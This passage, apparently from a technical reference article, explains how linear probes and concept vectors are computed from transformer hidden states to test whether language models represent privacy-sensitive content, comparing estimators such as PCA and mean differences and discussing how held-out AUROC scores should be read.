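# Linear probes and concept vectors as evidence that language models represent privacy-sensitive content

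## Hidden states, concept vectors and what counts as private

Researchers use linear probes and concept vectors to test whether a neural network's internal computations carry information about a concept. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, which it changes step by step to predict the next word. Researchers collect these lists for texts with and without the concept, look for a direction along which the two groups differ, and check whether that direction also separates new texts. They have done this for honesty, emotion and harmfulness, and more recently for privacy.

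Researchers study privacy in language models mostly for practical reasons. Models now handle emails, medical notes and scanned documents, and they sometimes disclose information that a discreet person would withhold. If a model already distinguishes private from harmless content internally, developers could monitor that signal or strengthen it, perhaps without retraining the model. Studies usually find that private and harmless texts have similar representations in a model's early layers and more distinct ones in its later layers. How to interpret this finding depends on what the researchers measured inside the model and how they defined "private", since definitions vary considerably between experiments.

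### One sentence inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of similar layers. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It might split "Dana's number is 555 0142." into "Dana", "'s", "number", "is", "555", "014", "2" and the full stop. The model then looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token. In the smallest version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At the start, the vector for "2" holds little beyond the token's identity and, in some models, its position, so it would be nearly the same in an unrelated text.

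Each layer then does two things. Its attention part moves information between positions: it takes in the vectors at the current token and at all earlier tokens, and computes an update for the current one. Its feed-forward part works on each position separately and computes a second update. The layer adds both to what was already there:

state after the layer = state before the layer + attention update + feed-forward update

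Each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, which is why the running sum is called the residual stream. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains this and credits the term to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

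A hidden state is the value of this running sum at one token position after one layer. The sentence about Dana has eight tokens, so a model with 32 layers produces 256 hidden states for it, or about a million numbers, and researchers have to choose which ones to examine. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "Dana" is the same whether the sentence goes on to give her phone number or her favourite colour. The hidden state at the final full stop can carry information about everything before it, including the fact that the digits form a phone number and that the number belongs to Dana. Most of the privacy experiments therefore use the hidden state at the last token and repeat the measurement at every layer.

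### Probes, concept vectors and projections

Suppose a toy model's hidden states have three numbers instead of 4,096. At some layer, the last token of "Call Dana on 555 0142" has the hidden state (2, 1, 3), and the last token of "Call a taxi at half past nine" has (1, 4, 0.5). A researcher has a candidate concept vector for personal contact details, v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

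The projection of a hidden state onto v is their dot product: multiply the numbers pairwise and add up.

- Dana: 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6
- Taxi: 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0

Each text now has a single score, and the text with the phone number has the higher one. The two texts differ most in the second number of their hidden states, but that number doesn't affect the scores because v has a zero there. A projection keeps only the part of a hidden state that lies along v. This makes the score easy to interpret, but readers can also easily infer too much from it.

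A linear probe is a classifier built on the same arithmetic. It multiplies the hidden state by a set of weights, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability that the text has the concept. With v as the weights and −2.3 as the constant, Dana's text comes out at +1.3, or a probability of about 0.79, and the taxi text at −1.3, or about 0.21. The points where the sum is zero form a flat plane at right angles to the weights, with Dana's text on one side and the taxi text on the other. If such a plane divides all the positive texts from all the negative ones, the two groups are linearly separable. A trained probe therefore also yields a direction, and a direction plus a threshold works as a probe. Researchers train a probe on labelled hidden states to make as few errors as possible, whereas a concept vector may simply be one group's average hidden state minus the other's.

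To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the direction v to its hidden states (or to its weights) and observe whether its behaviour changes.

### Where the method comes from

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes for image classifiers. Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's output and kept the probes from influencing the network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probe's error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, with almost no increases along the way. The rise in separability with depth reported in the privacy experiments is therefore an older pattern, first found in work unrelated to privacy. Alain and Bengio also ran probes on a small digit-recognition network before any training. The random layers alone reduced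 the error from 8% to 2%, so a good probe score does not by itself prove that the network has learned anything.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept vectors in the sense used here. The paper sets out a way to test image models for concepts that are not among the models' own categories, such as "striped". The user defines a concept by supplying examples, sometimes as few as 30 images from a search engine. A linear classifier then separates the examples from random images, and the concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

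*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to large language models and to concepts such as honesty and power-seeking. The researcher puts each text into a template that asks about the concept ("the amount of happiness in the following"), records the hidden state at the last token, and extracts a "reading vector" from the differences between texts. A text's score is the dot product of its hidden state with that vector. Between 5 and 128 texts are typically enough to find the vector. Zou and colleagues found that showing the model a vivid example without a question about it does not guarantee a clear signal. Because the template adds such a question, the hidden state represents the text and the question together, which is slightly different from the text as the model would process it in ordinary use. They also state that this kind of reading establishes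 a correlation, and that causal claims need experiments that change the hidden states.

Two later papers apply variants of this method to privacy. *Defeating Cerberus* (Zhang, Akkus and colleagues, 2025) looked for a direction for personal identifiers, and *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) looked for a direction for inappropriate sharing. Both report clear separation in later layers, but they measure different things, so they are not two confirmations of one result.

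### Four meanings of "privacy-sensitive"

In the narrowest sense, a text is privacy-sensitive if it contains personal identifiers such as names, addresses, email addresses or phone numbers. Zhang and colleagues take their definition from the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, which covers all information relating to "an identified or identifiable natural person". They decline to draw a precise line and work mainly with addresses, emails and phone numbers. The legal definition is far wider, because Alex's depression is information relating to Alex even if no address appears with it.

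In another sense, a text is sensitive if disclosing it would hurt somebody, for example by getting them fired or ending a friendship. This is probably the closest to what people mean by a secret. Such a text has no fixed form and can consist entirely of common words.

On the account that many privacy researchers now prefer, privacy is not a property of the text at all. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, proposed this theory in 2004 under the name contextual integrity. It holds that privacy consists in information flowing in line with the norms of the context it came from. To describe a flow, one fills in five parameters, which Wang and colleagues list as follows:

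- the data subject, whom the information is about
- the sender, who passes it on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the information type, such as a diagnosis or a salary
- the transmission principle, the terms on which it passes: in confidence, with consent, under a legal duty

In their example, Steve confides in his close friend Nancy about his struggles with his sexual orientation. Steve is both data subject and sender, Nancy is the recipient, and the transmission principle is voluntary self-disclosure. This flow is acceptable. If Nancy then tells Bob, the data subject and information type stay the same, but the sender, recipient and transmission principle change, and the new flow is a violation.

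Wang and colleagues treat three of the five parameters (information type, recipient and transmission principle) as determining whether a flow is appropriate, and the other two as merely naming the actors. They support this with a steering experiment in which adding the other two directions mostly made the results worse. This seems too hasty a reading of the theory, because the sender can matter too. A patient giving their diagnosis to a newspaper is very different from their doctor doing so. One could attribute that difference to the transmission principle (consent in one case, breach of duty in the other), but then the choice of three parameters depends partly on how one classifies such differences.

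The last meaning of "private" covers sensitive information that a model infers from a text or picture that does not state it. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take images as well as text and can use small visual cues to guess where a photograph was taken. No address appears in the input, so a filter that scans it for identifiers would not detect the location.

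Chen and colleagues combine this with Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. They ask whether an answer should stop at a vague region, name a country or city, or give the exact location. An exact answer may be fine for a public landmark but intrusive for a private home. Their labels depend only on what the image shows, not on who is asking or why, so they use only part of Nissenbaum's idea.

The four meanings overlap in easy cases. A leaked spreadsheet of patients' names, home addresses and diagnoses is sensitive on nearly any account. They come apart in cases like these:

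| Case | Contains a personal identifier? | Would disclosure harm someone? | Breaks the norms of its context? | Must the model infer the private fact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's helpline number in an advertisement | No, though it looks like one | No | No | No |
| "My friend has an eating disorder", told in confidence and repeated at lunch | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A doctor discusses Alex's depression with a consulting specialist | Only a first name | Yes, in the wrong hands | No | No |
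| The same doctor discusses it at a dinner party | Only a first name | Yes | Yes | No |
| A photograph of a private house, with the question where it is | No | Possibly | Depends on who asks and why | Yes |

Even the first meaning is ambiguous for the helpline number. A detector based on digit patterns would flag it because it has the form of a phone number, but the legal definition would exclude it because it relates to no natural person. If a model's "personal identifier" direction gives helpline numbers high scores, the direction is tracking the format.

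The eating disorder comes from a scenario by Wang and colleagues in which Alex has confided in a colleague, Cameron, and another colleague asks over a team lunch why Alex has been away so much. The scenario contains no address, email or phone number, and removing the first name, as in the table, leaves no identifier. Everyone at the lunch would still know who was meant. A lawyer might fairly call Alex "identifiable" for that reason, but this depends on what the listeners already know, which the sentence does not contain. A system that protects only contact details would not stop this secret from being disclosed.

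The two diagnosis cases also come from Wang and colleagues, who use them as a matched pair with the same doctor, patient and illness. Counting identifiers gives the same result for both, as does any rule based only on whether depression is a sensitive topic. Distinguishing the cases requires considering the recipient and the terms of the conversation.

### How contrast pairs fix the meaning

A concept vector has no label attached. The researcher supplies the word "privacy"; the mathematics supplies a direction along which the positive examples differ from the negative ones. The toy model shows what can go wrong. Suppose, as is never so neatly true of real models, that its three numbers have clean meanings. The first is 1 if the text has contact details, the second is 1 if the flow breaks a norm, and the third is 1 if the topic is illness. The helpline advertisement is then (1, 0, 0), the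 talk with the specialist (0, 0, 1) and the dinner-party gossip (0, 1, 1). Three researchers each compute a "privacy direction" by subtracting a negative example from a positive one and scaling the result to length 1:

| Positive and negative example | Direction | Helpline | Specialist | Dinner party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence with a private phone number; the same sentence without it | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
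| The diagnosis at the dinner party; the diagnosis told to the specialist | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The diagnosis at the dinner party; a remark about the weather | (0, 0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The last three columns show the projections. The first researcher's direction ranks a harmless advertisement above a real breach of confidence. The third researcher's direction is misleading because it would separate new medical gossip from new remarks about the weather without error, but would still place a proper consultation between doctors well above small talk, since half of what it reflects is the topic of illness.

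When Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the three top-ranked pictures showed pinstripes, presumably because executives wear suits and ties. Even a randomly chosen set of images produces a vector. To guard against meaningless ones, they trained each vector many times, typically 500, against different random images and kept only those that gave consistent results. For language models, Zou and colleagues found that pairs of texts can work better when the two texts are alike except for the target concept.

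Zhang and colleagues used sentences with identifiers as positives and sentences without them as negatives, and paired them at random. They also put an introduction before every sentence, which mentioned "sensitive" information for the positives and "no private information" for the negatives. The two groups therefore differ in identifiers, topic, and the wording of the introduction. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a "composite concept", covering both recognition of identifiers and the potential for harm if they leak. That may be right, but we cannot tell from their examples how much each part contributes. Since no pair varied the recipient, nothing in the procedure would make the direction reflect the norms of a context.

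For their main comparison, Wang and colleagues wrote 500 matched pairs covering ten types of information, with the same person and the same content on both sides. The identifiers therefore cancel out, so a direction computed from the pairs can't simply be detecting them. However, the recipient and the transmission principle change together within each pair. The dinner party differs from the consultation in who is listening, why the doctor is talking, and how formal the setting is. The direction could therefore track the privacy violation or the difference between casual and professional settings.

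Wang and colleagues therefore built a further set of texts that varies one parameter at a time, with 100 base situations for each of three parameters and five values for each situation, 1,500 texts in total. In the example they print, a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic illness, and the person asking about it is a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. This isolates the recipient very well, but the text also states that Jordan has given explicit permission to share the information, so arguably all five flows are acceptable. A direction computed from these texts can therefore separate journalists from specialists without separating violations from proper disclosures.

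## How a concept vector is computed

After writing the contrast pairs, a researcher has to turn several hundred hidden states into one direction. Most use one of three estimators: the difference between the two class means, the first principal component of the differences within pairs, or the weights of a logistic regression. These can give quite different directions from the same texts at the same layer. Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use the principal component, which can miss a concept that the other two detect easily. Whether it misses the concept can change from one layer to the next, so a curve that rises with depth may be partly due to the estimator.

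### The three estimators

All three start from the same hidden states, usually those at the last token. Each computes one direction per layer, so a model with 32 layers yields 32 directions. Below, h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states of a positive and a negative text at one layer.

The difference of class means is the simplest. Average the positive hidden states to get μ₊, average the negative ones to get μ₋, and subtract:

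δ = μ₊ − μ₋

Dividing δ by its length gives the concept vector. It points from the negatives to the positives by construction, so nobody has to choose its sign. If the texts come in pairs, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same δ.

Principal component analysis, or PCA, is a general method for finding the directions along which a cloud of points spreads out most. For concept vectors it works like this:

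1. Pair each positive text with a negative one and subtract their hidden states: d = h⁺ − h⁻.
2. Find the direction v of length 1 that makes the sum of the squared projections, (v · d)², as large as possible. This is the first principal component.
3. Choose a sign. Since v and −v give the same sum, the researcher uses labelled texts to check which of the two gives positives the higher scores.

Many versions also subtract the average difference from every d before step 2. This can remove what the researcher is looking for, as explained below.

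PCA is attractive partly because it hardly needs labels. By default, Zou and colleagues pair texts at random, without checking which ones show the concept, and use labels only to set the vector's sign and pick the layer. They see this as a way to avoid annotators' biases.

Logistic regression trains a linear probe of the kind described earlier. It models the probability that a text is positive as

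P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and adjusts the weights w and the constant b in small steps to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The direction is w divided by its length. With thousands of weights and only a few hundred texts, many different planes can separate the training texts without error, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to settle on one of them. Wang and colleagues also standardise the hidden states first: they subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation. To get a direction in the original space, they then divide each weight by the same standard deviation.

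The probe is closely related to the difference of means, δ. Suppose both classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The ideal probe weights are then proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. Compared with δ alone, this gives less weight to directions in which texts vary a lot and more to those in which they vary little. This helps classification, but it also means that a small, very consistent difference between the two groups, such as a stock phrase in every positive text, can get a large weight.

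### What the first principal component picks up

Suppose a researcher pairs each positive text with a randomly chosen negative one, as Zhang and colleagues did, and does not subtract the average difference. The average squared projection of the differences onto v is vᵀMv, where M = E[ddᵀ] is the second-moment matrix of the differences and E stands for the average over all pairs. The first component is the direction for which this is largest (the top eigenvector of M). Three facts give M:

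- The average difference is the gap between the class means: E[d] = μ₊ − μ₋ = δ.
- Randomly paired texts vary independently of each other, so their covariances add up: Cov(d) = Σ₊ + Σ₋.
- For any random vector, the second moment is the covariance plus the mean times its own transpose: E[ddᵀ] = Cov(d) + E[d]E[d]ᵀ.

Putting these together:

M = Σ₊ + Σ₋ + δδᵀ

Only the last term depends on the gap between the classes. Along a direction v it contributes (v · δ)², which is largest when v points along δ. The other two terms cover everything that varies within the classes, including topic, length, formality and the last word of the text. The component therefore matches the concept only if the gap outweighs this other variation. If it doesn't, PCA still returns a direction, and the researcher can't tell from the calculation that it tracks something else.

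Matched pairs make the concept easier to isolate because texts with the same topic and length share much of their variation, which cancels in the subtraction. Cov(d) then becomes Σ₊ + Σ₋ − C − Cᵀ, where C is the covariance between the two members of a pair. This would explain why Zou and colleagues got better results from pairs that were alike except for the concept.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) gives the general form of the result as the covariance of the differences plus the mean difference times its transpose, and notes that PCA and the difference of means agree when the second term dominates. It compares both estimators, fitted to the same training texts at the same layers, for 17 concepts in six models. PCA did worse where the variation between pairs was much larger than the gap between classes. Researchers can detect this risk before scoring any new texts by computing both directions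 and checking whether they agree.

### A worked example with two axes

The following example is this reference's own calculation and uses invented numbers. Suppose hidden states at some early layer vary along only two perpendicular axes, independently and with bell-shaped distributions. One axis tracks privacy, with a mean of −1 for harmless texts, a mean of +1 for sensitive texts, and a variance of 0.25 within each class. The other axis tracks text length, with the same mean for both classes and a variance of 4 within each class.

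With random pairing and no centring, the formula for M gives each axis a total:

- Concept axis: 0.25 + 0.25 + 2² = 4.5
- Length axis: 4 + 4 + 0² = 8

The first component is the length axis. Sensitive and harmless texts have the same distribution of lengths, so projections onto it don't separate the two. Their AUROC, the chance that a random sensitive text scores above a random harmless one, is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

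The two classes are nevertheless almost perfectly separable. On the concept axis, the score of a random sensitive text minus the score of a random harmless one has mean 2 and variance 0.5. This difference is positive with probability Φ(2/√0.5) = Φ(2.83), or about 0.998, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability is the AUROC of a probe on the concept axis. The difference of class means is (2, 0), which lies along the same axis, so it has the same AUROC.

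Suppose the length variance falls to 1 per class at a later layer and nothing else changes. The length axis now totals 2 and the concept axis still totals 4.5, so the first component switches to the concept and its AUROC jumps from 0.5 to 0.998. Somebody looking at a plot of these scores might well conclude that the model begins to represent privacy between the two layers, although the concept's separation never changed. A probe's AUROC would be the same at both layers.

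Real curves tend to be smoother than this, and the example can show why. Suppose sensitive texts are also slightly longer, with a gap of 0.5 between the class means on the length axis. The first component is then a mixture of the two axes, and as the length variance per class falls from 4 to 2.25 to 1, its AUROC rises from 0.64 to 0.85 to 0.99. The ideal probe stays at 0.998 throughout. In the early layer, the difference of means scores 0.98, a little below the probe, because it includes the length gap without discounting it for noise. A gradual rise is therefore no better evidence than a sudden one that the concept itself has become clearer. (There are other reasons for separation to grow with depth, some of which do involve the concept.)

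Keeping more than one component would also help. In the original early layer, the second component is the concept axis, so texts that overlap completely on the first component would form two clear clusters in a two-dimensional plot. Zhang and colleagues report that layers with little separation on one component had distinct clusters on two. This fits the explanation above, but it doesn't show what their first component captured.

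### Why the order of subtraction matters

Standard PCA describes how points spread around their average, so most software subtracts the average first. For differences that all run from negative to positive, that average is δ. What remains after subtracting it is the covariance alone:

E[(d − δ)(d − δ)ᵀ] = Σ₊ + Σ₋

The δδᵀ term is now gone. In the worked example, the total along the concept axis is 0.5 instead of 4.5, and the first component follows length unless the length variance is below 0.25 per class.

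| Length variance per class | Length axis total | Concept total, not centred | AUROC, not centred | Concept total, centred | AUROC, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.998 |

Better pairs don't solve this problem and can make it worse. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which the two members of every pair differ by the same vector. Averaging the differences recovers that vector perfectly. But centring the differences before applying PCA makes them all zero, so PCA can't find a direction.

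The remedy is to randomise the order of subtraction, using d or −d with equal probability for each pair. The average is then close to zero, so centring removes almost nothing. The second-moment matrix still includes δδᵀ, because (−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ and the random signs leave the matrix unchanged. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, has an option with the same effect. It subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members, which leaves d/2 and −d/2, and runs PCA on both. Its other option uses differences that are all subtracted in the same order, so the outcome depends on whether the PCA routine centres its input.

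Zou and colleagues avoid the problem by making the differences run both ways. For a function such as lying, they multiply every other difference by −1. For a concept, they subtract one text from another without regard to their labels. In a balanced set, about half of these random pairs contain two texts of the same class and add nothing to the gap. As a result, δδᵀ gets only half its weight, and the concept axis in the example would total 2.5, which is more than the total for length in the later layer (2) but less than in the earlier one (8). Zou and colleagues report more consistent results when the concept varies more within pairs, as one would expect. They also scale each difference to length 1, which limits the influence of unusually large differences and makes the formula approximate.

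Reusing Zou and colleagues' method without the alternating order gives a different estimator. Floyed (2024), in *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers*, adapted the code they released. The adapted code subtracts the mean of whatever vectors it receives, fits PCA, and then sets the sign from labels. Subtracting the mean removes the gap between the two classes unless the differences run both ways. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) summarises the method as subtracting, centring and taking the first component, and omits the alternating order that makes centring safe.

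Centring the differences may be reasonable when the aim is to predict how one item will differ from another, since variation around the average shift could be what is needed. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares a model's hidden states when a supplied passage conflicts with other evidence and when it agrees, centres the differences, and uses the first component partly as a feature for prediction. Centring is a much worse choice for finding the average shift itself. *Geometric Evolution Maps* does not treat the axis of greatest variation between pairs as a way to read a concept.

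The two privacy studies differ on this point. The formula in Zhang and colleagues' paper sums squared projections without subtracting a mean, so it keeps δδᵀ. However, they describe it as maximising variance. If they ran a standard PCA routine on differences all taken in the same direction, the routine would have subtracted the mean and so removed the gap that the formula keeps.

Wang and colleagues say that they mean-centre the differences between their matched pairs. Taken literally, this removes the average difference between appropriate and inappropriate sharing, and leaves a direction along which the pairs differ from one another. Such a direction can still track the concept if that difference is large in some pairs and small in others, but this is an unreliable way to find the concept. Their first component performed poorly on an outside benchmark where a logistic probe did well, and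 they interpret this as evidence that a single direction cannot capture privacy. Centring is a simpler explanation, and the logistic probe also uses only a single direction.

### How the estimators compare in practice

Large comparisons mostly favour the two estimators that use labels. *AxBench* (2025) tested methods for detecting 500 concepts in language models, with 144 training examples and about 72 test examples per concept. The difference of means had an average AUROC of 0.942 and the linear probe 0.940, compared with 0.712 for the method of Zou and colleagues and 0.652 for PCA on the hidden states themselves. Across the four test settings, the difference of means stayed between 0.921 and 0.955, while Zou and colleagues' method ranged from 0.572 to 0.809. One would expect such wide variation if a principal component finds the concept only when little else varies more than the concept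 does.

For image models, *SwordBench* (2026) found that logistic regression and a similar classifier detected concepts best, but simpler statistical estimators often steered the models more successfully in easier settings. The best estimator therefore depends on whether the direction is meant for detection or steering.

A probe can be highly accurate even if its weights change considerably with the training texts. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) repeatedly split its topics into two halves, computed a direction from each half, and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For English texts read at the last token in one model, the similarity was 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for the probe weights. For Hausa, it was 0.708 and 0.298. The comparison somewhat favours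 the difference of means, because the researchers chose the layers where it was most stable. Still, the results suggest caution about treating probe weights as the direction in which a model stores a concept.

*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* (2023) shows the same problem in Llama-2-7b-chat. The dataset contains pairs of everyday events, one more pleasant than the other. Logistic regression was the most accurate method, picking the more pleasant event about 83% of the time, but its direction had little in common with those from any other method, and steering with it worked markedly worse in later layers. The researchers suspected that it relied on correlations that help classification but don't affect the model's output. The difference between the hidden states for "Love" and "Hate" reached about 78% accuracy with no training data, and even random directions reached around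 60% in later layers once the researchers had oriented them correctly.

They also tried ablation, removing each direction from the hidden states and training a new classifier on what was left, using separate training data. The new classifier performed poorly after they removed either the difference of means or the first principal component of the pair differences. Removing the logistic regression direction made no noticeable difference, so the hidden states still contained plenty of information about pleasantness that the probe had not used. PCA's good result is consistent with the derivation. The dataset puts the more pleasant event first in some pairs and second in others, so the differences point in both directions and centring does little harm.

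Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) compared the difference of means with PCA in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They looked for a direction that separates correct from incorrect programs in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and varied the estimator, the prompt, the token position and the source of the training pairs. To test a direction, they used it to choose the one correct program from four candidates, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

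Ribeiro and colleagues found that the difference of means generally beat PCA on both of their benchmarks. The choice between these methods was the only design choice whose better setting did not depend on the benchmark. For example, using the last token's hidden state and a prompt that asked about correctness, the difference of means succeeded on 63% to 69% of BigCodeBench tasks, depending on the model, against 56% to 63% for PCA. Their explanation is much like the derivation above: PCA can lose correctness altogether if length or formatting varies more, while the difference of means retains correctness but mixes it with everything else that differs systematically between the two groups.

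That mixture is a reason to prefer pairs that differ only in the concept, and Ribeiro and colleagues tried this too. They inserted a single bug into each of a set of correct programs and computed directions from the resulting pairs. On BigCodeBench, the difference of means scored 83.3% on new pairs of the same kind, but only 19.6%, which is below chance, when choosing among the benchmark's own candidate programs. It had scored 56.7% on that second task when computed from pairs made with the benchmark's ordinary failed attempts. Distinguishing a program from a copy with one bug evidently differs from judging programs written independently. Changing the estimator made almost no difference, as PCA trained on the single-bug pairs scored 81.4% and 20.0% on the two tasks.

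## What a score on held-out pairs means

A direction's accuracy depends on the texts it is tested on, as Ribeiro and colleagues' tests on code showed. Privacy experiments still tend to report one headline number, such as the pairwise accuracy of over 95% that Zhang and colleagues give for personal identifiers. Interpreting that number requires knowing which texts the researchers tested and how they paired them.

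### Why the training texts can't test a direction

Hidden states have so many dimensions that a plane can separate several hundred texts whatever their labels are. In two dimensions, for example, a straight line can separate three points under all eight possible labellings, provided the points don't lie on one line. For the four corners of a square, a line can separate all but two of the 16 possible labellings, those in which adjacent corners always have different labels.

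In d dimensions, a plane can separate up to d + 1 points however they are labelled, as long as the points are in general position (with no three on one line, for example). For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the limit is 4,097 texts. A researcher could label 1,000 texts "private" or "harmless" by tossing a coin and still find a plane that separates the two groups perfectly.

This follows from a counting formula, of which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. For p points in d dimensions, and a plane that need not pass through the origin, the share of labellings that a plane can separate is

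2 × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, d)] / 2ᵖ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the square this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) / 16, or 14 out of 16. If p is at most d + 1, the bracket adds up to 2ᵖ⁻¹ and the share is 1. The theorem's namesake, Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, showed that the share is still one half when there are two points per adjustable weight. With 4,096 weights and a constant, that is 8,194 texts.

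Cover also asked what a plane that separates the training points implies about a new point. If there are no more training texts than dimensions, some of the planes that fit them perfectly put a new text on the private side and others put it on the harmless side. A perfect fit is then no evidence of how to classify the new text. Cover proved his results for random labels and set aside the possibility that real categories bunch together. Held-out data test for this, because if private texts do bunch together, a direction computed from some of them should also work on the rest.

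The difference of class means has the same problem, even though it involves no search for a good plane. Suppose the hidden states are pure noise, spread equally over 4,096 dimensions, and a researcher assigns 500 texts to each class at random. By chance, the two class averages will be about √(2 × 4,096 / 500), or 4 standard deviations, apart. Each text contributed to its own class's average, so the training texts get an AUROC of about 0.998 along this meaningless direction, while new texts would get 0.5. Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

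Choosing a layer also requires its own data, because the highest of 32 held-out scores is partly luck. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which trains probes to detect errors, chooses the layer by cross-validation. For each layer, it trains a probe on four fifths of the texts, scores it on the remaining fifth, repeats this until every fifth has been scored, and averages the results. The highest average is still slightly too high, so researchers who want a clean estimate need another set of texts that they score only once.

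### Pairwise accuracy is the AUROC

Suppose three sensitive texts have projections of 3.6, 2.0 and 1.2, and three harmless ones have 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2. They form nine sensitive-harmless pairs. The sensitive text has the higher projection in every pair except 1.2 against 1.5, so the pairwise accuracy is 8/9, or about 0.89.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of sensitive texts scoring above a threshold (vertically) against the share of harmless texts scoring above it (horizontally), as the threshold falls from above the highest score to below the lowest. With three texts of each kind, the curve moves up by a third when the threshold passes a sensitive text and right by a third when it passes a harmless one. Each step to the right adds a column whose height is the share of sensitive texts that outscored that harmless text. The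 heights are 2/3 for the harmless text that scored 1.5 and 1 for each of the other two, so the area is (2/3 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 8/9.

The columns count the correctly ordered pairs, so pairwise accuracy and AUROC always agree if a tie counts as half. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which compares automated reviewers of scientific papers, treats them as the same statistic. The 95% in Zhang and colleagues' paper is therefore an AUROC of 0.95, if they compared positives and negatives without matching them.

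### Matched pairs can score much higher

With matched pairs, a researcher can also compare each sensitive text only with its own harmless counterpart. This separate measure can give a very different number.

Suppose a text's projection is the sum of three parts. The concept adds 1 if the text is sensitive, the topic adds an amount that varies between topics with a standard deviation of 2, and noise adds an amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The topic and noise amounts are normally distributed, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

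- In a matched pair, both texts have the same topic, which cancels. The difference has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2 × 0.3²) = 0.42, so the sensitive text wins with probability Φ(1 / 0.42), or about 99%.
- In a random pair, the topics differ. The standard deviation is √(2 × (2² + 0.3²)) = 2.86, and the probability is Φ(1 / 2.86), or about 64%.

The hidden states and the direction are the same in both cases. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which a classifier can rank well within every cluster of data and still have a poor overall AUROC because its scores aren't comparable across clusters.

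Shared topic can also push the overall score up. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, examined claims that a model's early hidden states reveal whether it will solve a maths problem. A reconstruction of one published probe had an AUROC of 0.849 over all pairs of successful and failed attempts, but 0.496 when both attempts were at the same problem. The probe had apparently learned to recognise hard problems, and had no detectable information about how a particular attempt was going. Bulut separates the two parts like this:

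AUROC over all pairs = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In a comparable privacy dataset, most of the sensitive texts would be medical and most of the harmless texts would be about the weather. A direction for illness would score very well on that dataset overall, but no better than chance within each topic.

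Matching the texts removes this advantage because both classes then contain the same topics. But AUROC compares every sensitive text with every harmless one, so very few of its comparisons are between matched texts. Wang and colleagues wrote 500 matched pairs, which give 250,000 comparisons. Only 500 of those are between matched texts, so λ is 0.002. Researchers who want the score on matched pairs alone have to compute it separately.

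Which of the two is more useful depends on the purpose. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026) addresses the same choice for exercise repetitions, which can be scored across people or within each person, and concludes that neither is "universally the correct deployment metric". A privacy monitor with one threshold for all texts has to work across topics, so the 64% is closer to what its developer needs to know. The 99% is more relevant to whether the model registers any difference between two versions of one story.

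### What 95% amounts to in practice

A classifier with 95% pairwise accuracy is usually wrong more than one time in twenty when it judges a single text, because deciding which of two texts is more sensitive is easier than judging one text alone.

If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, then

AUROC = Φ(gap / √2)

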